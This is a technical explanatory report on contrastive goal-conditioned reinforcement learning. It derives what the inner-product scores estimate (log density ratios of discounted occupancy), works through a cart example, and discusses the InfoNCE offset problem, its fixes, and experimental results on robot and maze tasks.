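# What the inner products of contrastive goal-conditioned representations estimate

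## Goals, future states and contrastive training

Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, to bring about a state that a person specifies by example. One neural network turns the agent's current state and a candidate action into a list of numbers, called a code, and a second network turns a possible goal into a code of the same length. Multiplying the two codes entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product. This is the score, which many papers call the critic. Training raises the score for states that followed the action in recorded experience and lowers it for states drawn at random. To pursue a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest score for that goal.

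Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the method this form in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. *PRTS* (2026) also contrasts real future states with random ones, and Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026) extend the method in *ViSA* to a robot arm and a robotic hand, both in simulation and on real hardware.

A fully trained score estimates how much more likely the goal is after this action than it is in general. This estimate depends on whose behaviour is followed, what stretch of time is considered, and which random states are used for comparison. Engineers make these choices when they set up the training, often for convenience, and each choice can change what the agent does when a person gives it a goal.

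### States, actions and values

For example, in Fetch Reach, a common simulated task, a robot arm has to move its gripper to a chosen point in free space. An attempt counts as a success if the gripper comes within 5 cm of that point.

The state describes the situation at one moment, for example through the arm's joint angles and speeds or a camera image. The action is the command the controller sends at one time step, such as a command to move slightly left. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, an alternating sequence of states and actions. The theory assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

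Reinforcement learning usually adds a reward, a number attached to each state, and the aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward. In the standard account, reviewed in *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), early reward counts for more than late reward. A reward k steps ahead has weight γ^(k−1), where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward at the next step has weight 1 and a reward 100 steps ahead has weight of about 0.37. The value function is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given state and action, if it follows a given policy afterwards. Once the agent has values for state-action pairs, it can choose the best available action by comparing them, without further planning.

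An ordinary policy is trained to maximize one reward, while a goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so a single network can move a robot arm's gripper to any point within reach. The commanded goal is the goal the agent was given while collecting a trajectory. The arm may well end up somewhere else, but the trajectory still shows how to reach that place, and contrastive training makes use of this.

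### Three ways to specify a goal

One option is a hand-written reward, such as 1 when the gripper is exactly at the target and 0 otherwise. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) point out in *C-Learning* that in a continuous space with some randomness, the chance of landing on one exact point is zero, so the value function is zero everywhere and gives the agent nothing to learn from. The programmer therefore has to add a tolerance, such as the 5 cm in Fetch Reach. If the state is a camera image, the programmer also needs code that recognises success from pixels.

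A hand-chosen distance gives a more gradual signal, because the agent's reward increases as it gets closer to the goal. But two states can be close in space and still many steps apart. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) gives the example of two states with adjacent coordinates, which can have very different values if a wall runs between them. An arm that greedily shortens the straight-line distance to its target will get stuck against such a wall.

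The remaining option is to supply an example of the desired state. For the arm, this could be a set of joint angles or a photograph of the arm in the right place. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) uses camera images for both the current state and the goal in its robotic experiments. The goal network encodes the example, and the policy takes actions that make the encoded state likely to follow. The training data determine what counts as near the goal, so nobody has to write a reward or pick a distance. There is some evidence that this learned nearness is sensible. Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent in a maze of nine rooms, then fitted a linear regression from its learned codes to the length of the shortest path around the walls. The contrastive codes predicted that length with less error than the codes of a more conventional goal-reaching method.

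Contrastive reinforcement learning uses example states as goals, as do all the cases below. The person who supplies an example gives up direct control over how success is defined, so it matters what the trained score measures.

### Discounted occupancy

To say that an action makes a state likely is incomplete until one says when. Discounted occupancy answers with a weighted average over all future times. For a goal g, a state s and an action a, it is

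μ(g | s, a) = (1−γ) · Σ γ^(k−1) · P(the state k steps later is g | s, a), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

*Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) uses this definition. The weights (1−γ)γ^(k−1) add up to 1, so μ is a probability distribution over future states. In a continuous space, μ is a probability density, and integrating it over a region, such as the 5 cm ball around the target, gives a probability.

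This distribution is appealing largely because it is easy to sample from. In practice, a program picks a moment in a recorded trajectory, draws a delay k from the geometric distribution P(k) = (1−γ)γ^(k−1), and looks up the state k steps later. This is equivalent to stepping forward once, then continuing with probability γ after each step and taking the state where the process stops. The samples describe the behaviour of the collecting policy, which produced the recordings and may be a mixture of many policies.

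The mean delay is 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the setting that Eysenbach and colleagues used. The distribution is skewed, with one step as the most likely delay. Half of all delays are 69 steps or fewer, and about one in twenty is longer than 300 steps.

The arm raises the occupancy of a goal by getting there soon and staying there, and staying matters more. If the gripper enters the 5 cm ball at step 10 and stays, the occupancy of the ball is 0.99^9, or about 0.91. If it enters at step 10 but has left by step 11, the occupancy is about 0.009. A slower arm that arrives at step 50 and stays gets 0.61, far more than the quick one that overshoots.

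The coin also gives a recursion. With probability 1−γ the walk stops at the next state, and otherwise it carries on from there as if it had just begun:

μ(g | s, a) = (1−γ) · P(next state is g | s, a) + γ · (average of μ(g | next state, next action))

This has the same form as the equation that ordinary value functions satisfy, because μ(g | s, a) divided by 1−γ is the value of (s, a) when the reward is 1 for each step spent at g and 0 elsewhere. A score built on occupancy can therefore serve as a value function.

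Papers differ on whether the sum includes the present moment. Eysenbach and colleagues start their general definition at delay zero. *C-Learning* starts its definition at delay one, with weights that add up to γ instead of 1, but starts its sampling formula at zero. Nakamura and colleagues write the sum from zero but draw delays from one upward. Including the present does not change the ranking of actions. It multiplies the other terms by γ and adds a term that is the same for every action, because the current state is already fixed. From here on, this report uses the formula above, with k starting at 1.

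### The successor representation

The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), who argued in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that a learner should treat two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them. His successor representation is a table with a row and a column for every state. Each entry is the expected number of future visits to the column's state by an agent that starts in the row's state, with later visits discounted by γ. Multiplying the table by 1−γ gives the occupancies, as Janner and colleagues show. At γ = 0.99, each row of Dayan's table sums to 100 discounted visits, and each row of occupancies sums to 1.

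The table was attractive because it separates where the agent goes from what it finds there. The value of a state is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward at the corresponding state. If the rewards change but the policy and environment do not, the table stays valid and only the list of rewards needs replacing. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a compromise between a full model of the environment, which can be used to answer almost any question about the future but is slow to use, and a stored value function, which is fast but tied to one task. A goal is an especially simple case because only one state has a reward, so the agent needs only a single entry of the table.

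A table cannot hold every possible camera image, however. Janner and colleagues replace it with a network that generates future states, so that one pass produces a sample from the discounted distribution over future states. Contrastive methods require less computation because they only score a state they are given and never generate one. Eysenbach and colleagues argue in *C-Learning* that classification is generally easier than estimating a density. The 2022 experiments support this for goals with more dimensions. A baseline that fitted a density to future states did best on a maze task where the goal was a two-dimensional position. When the researchers varied the goal from one to seven dimensions on a task of pushing an object with a robot arm, the contrastive method outperformed the baseline from four dimensions on.

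### A classifier for true and shuffled pairs

Contrastive training starts with an anchor, which is a state-action pair from the recorded trajectories. Its positive is a later state from the same trajectory, with the delay drawn from a geometric distribution. Its negatives are states drawn independently of the anchor, usually the future states of other anchors. The network learns to distinguish true pairs of anchor and future state from mismatched ones.

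One batch in Eysenbach and colleagues' implementation holds 256 anchors, each with its own future state. The program scores every anchor against every future, producing 65,536 scores from 512 codes. The 256 scores on the diagonal of the score matrix belong to true pairs and the rest to shuffled ones. The sigmoid 1/(1+e^(−f)) turns each score f into a probability that the pair is true, and the loss penalises the network for putting low probability on the correct label.

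The best possible classifier under this loss outputs the actual share of true pairs among all the pairs that look the same to it. If 80% of the times that a certain anchor and goal turn up together they are a true pair, no answer scores better on average than 0.8. Write p₊(g | s, a) for the probability of the goal among the anchor's positives and p₋(g) for its probability among negatives, and suppose that true and shuffled pairs are equally common. Then:

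1. By Bayes' rule, P(true | s, a, g) = p₊(g | s, a) / [p₊(g | s, a) + p₋(g)].
2. Dividing by P(shuffled | s, a, g), which has the same denominator, gives odds of p₊(g | s, a) / p₋(g).
3. The sigmoid makes f the logarithm of the odds, so the best score is f(s, a, g) = log [p₊(g | s, a) / p₋(g)].

The fraction in the last line is the density ratio. Its numerator is the discounted occupancy of g under the policy that collected the data, because the delays to the positives are geometrically distributed.

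If the target region makes up 2% of the futures that follow "move left" and 0.5% of the negatives, the odds are 4 to 1, the classifier's best output is 0.8, and the score is log 4, about 1.39. If the region makes up only 1% of the futures after "move up", the score there is log 2, about 0.69. A score of zero means the goal is as common after the action as it is among the negatives. Both actions' ratios have the same denominator, the 0.5% frequency among the negatives, so for a fixed goal the comparison between actions depends only on occupancy.

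The batch just described has 255 shuffled pairs for every true one, not the equal numbers assumed. If the loss weights all pairs equally, as in the code Eysenbach and colleagues print, the optimal score is lower by log 255, about 5.5, for every anchor and goal. This doesn't change the agent's choices, but the raw score estimates the log density ratio only after the constant is added back.

This technique also applies outside goal-conditioned learning. It comes from noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen developed for fitting statistical models. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a classifier's log-odds in the same way to compare an expert's states with a learner's. Other contrastive losses include InfoNCE, which trains a model to pick the positive out of a group of candidates.

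The derivation assumes an optimal classifier, which a trained network only approximates. With codes of 64 numbers each, as in the 2022 experiments, an inner product cannot reproduce every possible pattern of ratios. Nakamura and colleagues argue that states the agent seldom visits supply too few positive examples, so the score can be badly wrong for goals that are hard to reach.

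## Contrastive RL: the score as a value function

Eysenbach and colleagues connected the density ratio to value functions by picking a reward whose value function is the ratio's numerator. This is why an agent can choose its actions by the score alone.

### The reward behind the score

For a goal g, the reward is

r(s, a) = (1−γ) · p(next state is g | s, a)

At each step, the agent's reward is the probability of being at the goal at the next step, multiplied by 1−γ. On average, this is equivalent to a reward of 1−γ for every step spent at the goal. In a continuous space the probability becomes a density, so the reward can be positive even where a reward for hitting the goal exactly would always be zero. Computing this reward for a real robot would require an exact model of the robot's physics, but the algorithm doesn't need it because the reward appears only in the analysis.

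Reinforcement learning papers call the value of a state-action pair its Q-value, and the function that gives it the Q-function, Q(s, a). Proposition 1 of the 2022 paper equates the Q-function for this reward with the discounted occupancy of the goal. The proof is short:

1. Q(s, a) is the average of Σ γ^j · r(s_j, a_j) over all the trajectories that start with s and a, where j counts steps from 0.
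2. Inserting the reward gives (1−γ) · Σ γ^j · (average of p(next state is g | s_j, a_j)).
3. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the average in step 2 is the probability that the state j+1 steps after the start is g.
4. Writing k for j+1 gives (1−γ) · Σ γ^(k−1) · P(the state k steps later is g | s, a), which is μ(g | s, a), the discounted occupancy.

Delays start at zero in the printed proof, which requires an extra reward for agents that begin at the goal. The proof also omits a factor of γ when shifting the index. Neither the extra reward nor the missing factor changes which action is best.

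Putting Q in place of the occupancy in the density ratio, and writing p(g) for the frequency of the goal among the negatives, gives Lemma 4.1:

exp f*(s, a, g) = Q(s, a) / p(g)

Here f* is the optimal score. Q describes the policies that collected the data, averaged over their commanded goals, not a policy already pursuing g.

### A cart with two actions

Consider a cart on a track with positions 0, 1 and 2. It stands at position 0, the goal is position 1, and γ is 0.9. The cart has two actions. "Sprint" takes it to position 1 after one step and then to position 2, where it remains for ever. "Walk" leaves it at position 0 for two steps, brings it to position 1 at step 3 and stops it there. Either action settles the whole future, so there are no later choices to average over. (Strictly, the state has to include which of the two courses the cart is on, because its position alone does not determine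 where it goes next. The goal concerns only the position.)

After sprint, the agent is at the goal at step 1, which has a weight of 0.1, and at position 2 for all later steps, which have a total weight of 0.9. After walk, it is at position 0 at steps 1 and 2, with weights of 0.1 and 0.09, and at the goal for all later steps, with a total weight of 0.81. Suppose the two actions are the only anchors and are equally common. The goal then makes up (0.1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.455 of the negatives. The score is log(0.1/0.455) = −1.515 for sprint and log(0.81/0.455) = 0.577 for walk.

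| | Position 0 | Position 1 (goal) | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy after sprint | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Occupancy after walk | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Frequency among negatives | 0.095 | 0.455 | 0.45 |
| Score of sprint | −∞ | −1.515 | 0.693 |
| Score of walk | 0.693 | 0.577 | −∞ |

An agent that follows the score will walk rather than sprint. Sprinting gets the cart to the goal two steps earlier, but the cart passes straight through, so its occupancy there is 8.1 times smaller than with walking. Even a perfectly trained score therefore produces the wrong behaviour if the aim is only for the cart to touch position 1 as soon as possible.

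The frequency p(g) does not affect this choice, because it divides both Q-values. The two scores differ by log 0.81 − log 0.1 = 2.092, since p(g) = 0.455 cancels. This is useful because p(g) is hard to estimate for a goal such as a camera image.

The scores show which action suits a given goal, but not which goal the agent is more likely to reach. Sprint's score for position 2 and walk's score for position 0 are both 0.693, although the corresponding occupancies are 0.9 and 0.19. Position 0 is rare among the negatives, which raises its score.

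### What the raw score leaves out

In a batch of B anchors, each true pair comes with B−1 shuffled ones, which lowers every optimal score by log(B−1). With 256 anchors, the cart's scores for the goal would be −7.056 for sprint and −4.964 for walk, still 2.092 apart. Eysenbach and colleagues also weighted the loss to give true and shuffled pairs equal total weight and found no effect on performance, as expected if the imbalance only adds a constant to every score.

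In a continuous space Q is a density, not the chance of reaching the goal, so it can be greater than 1. If 81% of the futures after some action lie evenly along one centimetre of track, their density there is 81 per metre, or 0.81 per centimetre. The score does not depend on the unit, because the density among negatives changes by the same factor. A density also requires some randomness. In a deterministic simulator an action leads to one exact next state, which has weight 1−γ by itself, while the negatives are spread over a continuum. The optimal score for that next state would be infinite, but a network can only output a large finite number.

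The opposite problem appears in two cells of the cart's table. Sprint never visits position 0 and walk never visits position 2, so the optimal scores are minus infinity, which codes with finite entries cannot produce. These pairs appear in training only through shuffling, and every update lowers their score. The updates are proportional to the sigmoid of the score, so they shrink as it falls, and at −10 they are less than a ten-thousandth of their full strength. The final score depends on the network and the length of training, and indicates only that the goal is very unlikely. This doesn't affect the cart's choice of action, because the alternative scores higher than any large negative number. But if every available action is close to impossible for some goal, their ranking may reflect little more than leftover error.

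### Training fixes the score but not the codes

Write φ for the code of a state-action pair and ψ for the code of a goal. Take any invertible matrix A, multiply every φ by A, and multiply every ψ by the inverse of A's transpose. The inner products stay the same:

(Aφ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀψ) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀψ = φᵀψ

The loss depends on the codes only through these products, so both versions have exactly the same loss.

For the cart, sprint could have the code (1, 0), walk the code (0, 1) and the goal the code (−1.515, 0.577). The inner products are then the correct scores, and the goal's code is closer to walk's, at a distance of 1.57, than to sprint's, at 2.58. Multiplying the second entry of both action codes by ten and dividing the second entry of the goal code by ten leaves the scores unchanged. But walk's code becomes (0, 10) and the goal's becomes about (−1.515, 0.058), so the goal's code is now closer to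 sprint's, at 2.52, than to walk's, at 10.06.

When the score is an inner product, "close" has to mean "high-scoring". This applies to the common explanation that contrastive learning pulls true pairs together and pushes shuffled pairs apart, and to Eysenbach and colleagues' description of their policy as choosing the action whose code is closest to the goal's. Ordinary distances between codes could be different in another, equally good pair of networks. This affects the two-dimensional maps of codes in their paper, which they made with t-SNE, because t-SNE arranges points according to their distances.

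Their linear regression from codes to path lengths in the nine-room maze is more reliable evidence, because the regression weights can absorb the matrix A. The contrastive codes also gave a lower error than codes from an untrained network with random weights, so the information about walls came from training and not just from the network's architecture.

Forcing every code to have length 1 would remove most of the freedom, but it would also confine the score to between −1 and 1. With 256 anchors in a batch, even a pair with a density ratio of 1 needs a score of about −5.5. A learned scaling factor can widen the range. The researchers tried normalised codes and a learned scale, and neither consistently improved performance.

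### From the score to a policy

With two actions, an agent can compute both scores and take the higher one. A robot arm has a continuous range of commands, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a separate policy network to find good ones. For each update, the program draws a state and a goal independently from stored experience. The policy network proposes an action, and the two encoders score it. The program then works out how a small change in the action would change the score, and adjusts the policy network's weights in the direction that raises it. The policy thus maximises

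average of f(s, a, g) ≈ average of [log Q(s, a) − log p(g)]

over states, goals and its own actions. The approximation sign stands for errors in the trained score. Here too p(g) drops out, even though the average covers many goals, because nothing the policy does can change it.

The logarithm does matter when one network serves many goals. Doubling a small occupancy adds as much to the average as doubling a large one, so the objective gives hard goals more weight than an average of plain Q-values would. For tasks with camera images, the objective also includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. If this bonus had a weight of 1, the best policy would take each action with probability proportional to its Q-value, so the cart would walk 89% of the time and sprint 11%.

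The full algorithm repeatedly fits the score, updates the policy and collects more trajectories. It starts with 10,000 random steps, stores up to a million and uses each step about 256 times. Because the stored steps come from both old and new policies, the score describes a mixture of them. The method is simpler than many of its competitors, which often need a second, slowly changing copy of the value network to keep training stable. On image tasks it was also faster, processing 105 batches per second against 28 for the researchers' implementation of DrQ, a method that trains on randomly altered copies of each image.

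### When the new policy is better than the old one

A standard way to improve a policy is to choose actions by its Q-values. In the cart example, a collecting policy that chooses by coin toss has an average occupancy of 0.455 at the goal. The updated policy always walks and has an occupancy of 0.81. The cart makes only one choice, so one update is enough. In a longer task, the Q-value of an action is the value of taking it and then following the old policy, so the agent needs repeated rounds of data collection and training.

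The usual argument for contrastive RL has a gap, because the score describes average behaviour over all commanded goals, and an agent heading for g will not continue like that average. Lemma 4.2 closes this gap by discarding data. For each stretch of trajectory from an anchor to a later state, a filter compares the probability that the policy produces the stretch under the commanded goal with the probability that it would produce the stretch if the later state were the goal. The filter drops the stretch if the ratio of these probabilities differs from 1 by more than a threshold ε.

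The lemma also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the classifier is optimal. Under these conditions, the new policy's expected discounted reward is at least that of the old policy minus 2γε/(1−γ), for every commanded goal. The proof combines an earlier result, that the filter keeps the Q-values for different commanded goals within ε of each other, with a textbook bound on how much errors of this size can reduce expected reward.

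The guarantee is weak at realistic settings. At γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 198ε. In a finite table, the expected reward is an occupancy and cannot exceed 1, so the bound is trivial unless ε is below about 0.005. Few long stretches would pass this filter. For example, if each action is 1% more probable under one goal than under the other, the ratio reaches 2.7 after 100 steps.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested several thresholds on an object-pushing task and a maze task and found that filtering could hurt performance. They left the filter out of their main experiments, which also use continuous states and imperfect classifiers. The lemma therefore doesn't cover any of their results, and the evidence that the method works in practice has to come from the experiments.

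### The 2022 experiments

The main comparison used simulated robots. Besides Fetch Reach, there were two tasks of pushing an object to a target, two mazes, and Sawyer Bin, in which an arm moves a block from one bin to another. A four-legged robot called the ant walks through one maze, and a point moves through the other. The arm tasks came in two versions, one with numerical states and one with 64-by-64-pixel images. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds.

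There were three baselines. Hindsight experience replay (HER) relabels recorded trajectories as if a state they later reached had been the goal, then trains an ordinary value function on them. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning (GCBC) imitates the actions in trajectories that happened to reach the goal. The third is the forward model that fits a density to future states.

With numerical states, most methods solved Fetch Reach, but only contrastive RL solved Sawyer Bin. Contrastive RL also did best on both pushing tasks, while the forward model did best on the ant maze. With images, contrastive RL beat the baselines on the three harder tasks. Its success rate on Sawyer Push and Sawyer Bin was below 50%, though no baseline made any progress on either. Adding established image-learning techniques to HER helped on some tasks, but HER still did worse than contrastive RL.

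In the test where contrastive RL overtook the forward model, adding goal dimensions also made the task harder, which may explain part of the gap between the two methods. Reaching a one-dimensional goal requires only the correct x-position for the gripper, whereas reaching a seven-dimensional goal requires the correct pose for both the gripper and the object.

A smaller experiment shows how much an agent's success can depend on the image. The researchers changed the scene for an agent trained to push an object. It succeeded in 78% of attempts in the original scene, 73% with a red object instead of a black one, and 87% with a different starting position for the arm. When the table was yellow instead of white, it failed every time. The researchers suggest this is because the table fills a large part of the image. The agent's success on the training distribution did not carry over to a colour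 change that a person would consider irrelevant to the goal.

The last experiments were offline, so the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings and could not collect more. A policy trained only to maximise the score may then choose actions that never appear in the recordings, where the score is mostly guesswork. The researchers therefore added a term that rewards the policy for imitating recorded actions. They also trained two or five separate scores and used the lowest.

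On AntMaze, a group of six maze datasets from the public D4RL benchmark, this version beat every baseline on five datasets. On large-diverse, one of the two datasets from the largest maze, its success rate was 54.1%, against 47.5% for implicit Q-learning (IQL), a strong offline method that learns from rewards. IQL did better on the simplest dataset, umaze, with 87.5% against 81.9%. On the two medium-sized mazes, contrastive RL was ahead of IQL by at most 2.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. The IQL figures came from earlier work, and IQL does not relabel goals, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of loss. The lead over GCBC, a median of 15 points, is better evidence of the score's effect, because GCBC is the offline method with the score's weight set to zero.

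### Deeper networks

The 2022 encoders had two hidden layers of 256 units each. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested far deeper ones. To keep training stable, they used residual connections, which let a signal skip blocks of layers, and a normalisation step after each layer. Their agents collected their own data in ten simulated tasks, and they measured how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near the goal.

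Going from 4 to 64 layers raised this number in every task. It rose from 12.6 steps to 649 for a simulated humanoid that has to reach a target, from 61 to 441 for the ant in a large maze, and from 308 to 762 for an arm pushing an object. The largest relative gain, a factor of 1,051 for the humanoid in a large maze, was a rise from 0.06 steps to only 59. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked there. In a maze with a wall in the way, an agent with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. Performance in that maze was still improving with encoders of 1,024 layers.

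These results concern a score closely related to the 2022 one. Wang and colleagues trained with the InfoNCE loss, and their score is the negative distance between the two codes. (They print the distance without a minus sign, but the loss only makes sense with one.) A distance constrains the codes more than an inner product does. Rotating or shifting all the codes together leaves the score unchanged, but stretching them changes it.

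Part of the benefit is that a deeper network approximates the density ratio better. In one maze, the ant has to start by moving away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network's score was high near the starting point, as if the wall did not exist, while the 64-layer network's score followed the corridor. An agent that acts on such an error will walk into the wall, even though the error does not appear in the formula for the optimal score.

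The data improve as well, since a better agent visits more places. In an experiment to separate the two effects, one network collected all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from them. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Extra capacity was of little use when the data did not cover the routes that mattered.

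This may help explain why depth has not helped offline, where the recordings are fixed. In two of three offline environments, performance fell sharply as depth increased from 4 to 64 layers, and in the third it improved slightly. Standard residual networks also don't seem to make full use of their layers. *ANCRe* (2026) proposes a way for a network to learn where to place its skip connections, and reports improvements over standard networks with 16 and 64 layers in the same contrastive setting.

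### Where the method stands in 2026

In the 2025 comparison, deep contrastive RL beat all the other goal-reaching methods in eight of the ten tasks, and ordinary value-learning methods gained nothing from more than four layers. A newer method, from *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), trains a network to predict the hitting time, the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal. With 32 layers, it clearly outperformed 64-layer contrastive RL in 7 of 12 environments. In a large ant maze made four times bigger, it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts, while contrastive RL succeeded in fewer than 30%.

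They attribute the difference partly to InfoNCE, which they think spreads codes too evenly and so separates states that should be close. The experiments do not isolate this cause, because the two methods also differ in what they predict. Contrastive RL still performed better in a difficult arm-pushing task.

The same work shows the cart's dilemma in a full-scale humanoid task. When the researchers trained the humanoid purely to minimise its hitting time, it reached the target in every attempt, but it lunged at full speed, fell over on arrival and spent almost no time at the goal. They corrected this by counting the goal as reached only after 32 consecutive steps there, which raised the time at the goal to nearly 600 steps out of 1,000. A score based on occupancy already favours staying, and it needs no tolerance to define a hit.

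Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, improve contrastive RL by giving the state-action network a sequence of three actions instead of one. The score then estimates how likely the goal is after the agent commits to all three. The change raised average success by 93% across 11 tasks with online data collection, and by 32% across 18 offline manipulation datasets. They argue this helps because three actions reveal more than one does about where a trajectory is heading, especially in noisy recordings.

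The unmodified method also performs unevenly in their offline results. On one set of recordings from a puzzle task, it succeeded in 58% of attempts, while the best of five non-contrastive methods managed 26%. On the noisy versions of the puzzles it averaged 9%, against 40% for the best alternative, and the three-action version closed most of that gap. On recordings of an ant exploring a medium-sized maze, the original method reached 5% and the three-action version 4%, while the best alternative reached 37%. These differences from the non-contrastive methods are large. Small ones would mean little, because Korniak and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from the benchmark's own paper and trained their own policies with a newer technique.

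## InfoNCE: a term the training leaves free

The binary loss trains the network to classify each pair of anchor and future state separately as real or shuffled. Many later methods, including the 1,000-layer networks, instead use the InfoNCE loss, which trains the network to pick out the real future state among several candidates. In published comparisons, InfoNCE has often done as well as the binary loss or better. But InfoNCE determines the score only up to an added term that can differ between actions, and if nothing controls that term, the agent may choose the wrong action.

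### Finding the real future in a line-up

For an anchor (s, a), the line-up consists of K candidate states g₁ to g_K. One is the anchor's positive and the others are negatives. The network scores all of them, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(candidate i is real) = exp f(s, a, gᵢ) / Σ exp f(s, a, gₖ), summed over k = 1, …, K

The InfoNCE loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the real future. In a batch of 256 anchors, each row of the score matrix contains one anchor's scores for 256 candidate futures, and the loss compares each score only with the others in its row.

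The best possible score follows from Bayes' rule:

1. The probability that gᵢ is the real future and the rest are random is proportional to p₊(gᵢ | s, a) times the product of p₋(gₖ) over all the other candidates.
2. Dividing by the product of p₋ over all K candidates leaves the density ratio r(gᵢ) = p₊(gᵢ | s, a) / p₋(gᵢ). The correct probability for candidate i is therefore r(gᵢ) / Σ r(gₖ).
3. The softmax matches this for every possible line-up only if exp f equals r times a factor that is the same for all candidates. The factor can differ between anchors, because no line-up contains more than one anchor.

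Taking logarithms gives

f*(s, a, g) = log [p₊(g | s, a) / p₋(g)] + c(s, a)

where the offset c(s, a) can be any function of the state and action. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, state this result and credit it to Ma and Collins (2018). In their derivation several values of x compete for one value of y, so the free function depends on y. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) has several values of y competing for one x, and there the free function depends on x. The offset always belongs to whatever stays fixed while the candidates vary.

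These works use InfoNCE to estimate mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The offset does not affect this estimate because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and so cancels. The number of candidates, K, does limit the estimate, which cannot exceed log K (about 5.5 for 256 candidates), however strongly the variables are related. The optimal score does not depend on K, as Poole and colleagues point out, so small batches can still train it.

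### How the cart ends up sprinting

In the cart example, sprint's correct scores are −1.515 for position 1 and 0.693 for position 2. If those two positions form a line-up, the softmax gives position 1 a probability of 9.9%, which is correct. Adding 3 to every sprint score changes these two to 1.485 and 3.693. This multiplies both exponentials by about 20, so the probability and the loss stay the same.

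The agent now chooses sprint over walk for position 1, because sprint's score has risen from −1.515 to 1.485 while walk's is still 0.577. The cart sprints through its goal and never comes back, even though the loss is at its minimum. Any offset that favours sprint by more than 2.092 has this effect. The binary loss would have penalised the change, because a score of 1.485 implies an 82% chance that sprint and position 1 are a true pair, when the correct figure is 18%.

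A network with inner-product scores can easily produce such an offset. If every goal code has one entry equal to 1, the matching entry in the state-action code is added to all of that anchor's scores. The gradients of the loss with respect to one anchor's scores sum to zero, so training never pushes those scores up or down together. The initial weights and the network's architecture determine the final offset.

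The part of the offset that depends on the action is the same for every goal, so it biases the agent towards the same actions whatever its goal. An offset that depends only on the state would not affect the choice of action, since the agent compares actions within one state. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) states that InfoNCE over rows does not by itself make scores comparable across actions.

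Scores for different goals after the same action can still be compared, because they share one offset. Sprint's scores for positions 1 and 2 differ by 2.208 both before and after the change, and 2.208 is the logarithm of the correct ratio, 9.1. As before, the comparison is between density ratios, not occupancies.

### Penalising the offset

Eysenbach and colleagues noticed the problem when they built a version of their method on InfoNCE, called contrastive RL (CPC) after contrastive predictive coding, the method that introduced the loss. They added a penalty for each anchor:

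0.01 · [log Σ exp f(s, a, gₖ)]²

The argument for the penalty starts from the average of the density ratio over the negatives, which is 1. Each goal appears among the negatives with probability p₋(g), which cancels the denominator of its ratio and leaves the sum of p₊(g | s, a) over all goals. If the score f is the log of this ratio plus an offset c, the average of exp f is e^c and its logarithm is c. The penalty is then roughly c², which is smallest when c is zero. The InfoNCE loss doesn't change with c, so even a small coefficient on the penalty should eventually bring c to zero.

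Eysenbach and colleagues ignore the real future's own term in the sum, an approximation they consider reasonable for large batches. They also replace the logarithm of a sample average with the logarithm of the true average, and acknowledge that this introduces a bias. They do not mention that the penalty contains a sum over K candidates rather than an average, which puts its minimum near c = −log K, or −5.5 for 256 candidates. This shift is harmless because it is the same for every action, and it puts the scores almost exactly where the unweighted binary loss does.

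The bias is a bigger problem because it varies between actions. Suppose one action's futures are spread like the negatives, so that its density ratio is 1 everywhere. A second action's futures all fall in a region that contains one negative in a thousand, and its ratio there is 1,000. With 256 candidates, including the real future, the logarithm of the sum averages 5.55 for the first action and about 7.08 for the second. The penalty therefore lowers the second action's scores by about 1.5 more. The second action still scores much higher for goals in its region, where its lead would be 6.9 without the penalty. But when two actions have similar occupancy at the goal, the penalty may favour the one with less predictable results.

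With the penalty, comparisons between actions are approximately valid, and comparisons between goals remain so. According to Li and colleagues, the later 1,000-layer networks also used the penalty. They keep it in their own method, which needs scores on a common scale because it adds a correction for episodes that end in failure.

### Subtracting the offset

Instead of training the offset away, a program can measure it and take it out:

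f̄(s, a, g) = f(s, a, g) − log [average of exp f(s, a, g′) over negatives g′]

The average is e^c, as before, so subtracting its logarithm removes c exactly. For the shifted sprint scores, the exponentials are 0, 4.41 and 40.17 at positions 0, 1 and 2, which make up 0.095, 0.455 and 0.45 of the negatives. The weighted average is 20.09, and its logarithm is 3. Subtracting 3 restores sprint's score of −1.515, so the cart walks again. Poole and colleagues use the same average to turn an arbitrary score into a proper probability distribution.

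Both kinds of comparison are valid after the subtraction if the estimated average is accurate. It can be far off for an action with narrowly concentrated futures. In the example with the thousandfold ratio, a sample of 256 negatives misses the important region 77% of the time. The estimated average is then much too low and the corrected score much too high, so here the error favours the action with the more predictable result. The program also has to score a new set of negatives for every action it considers.

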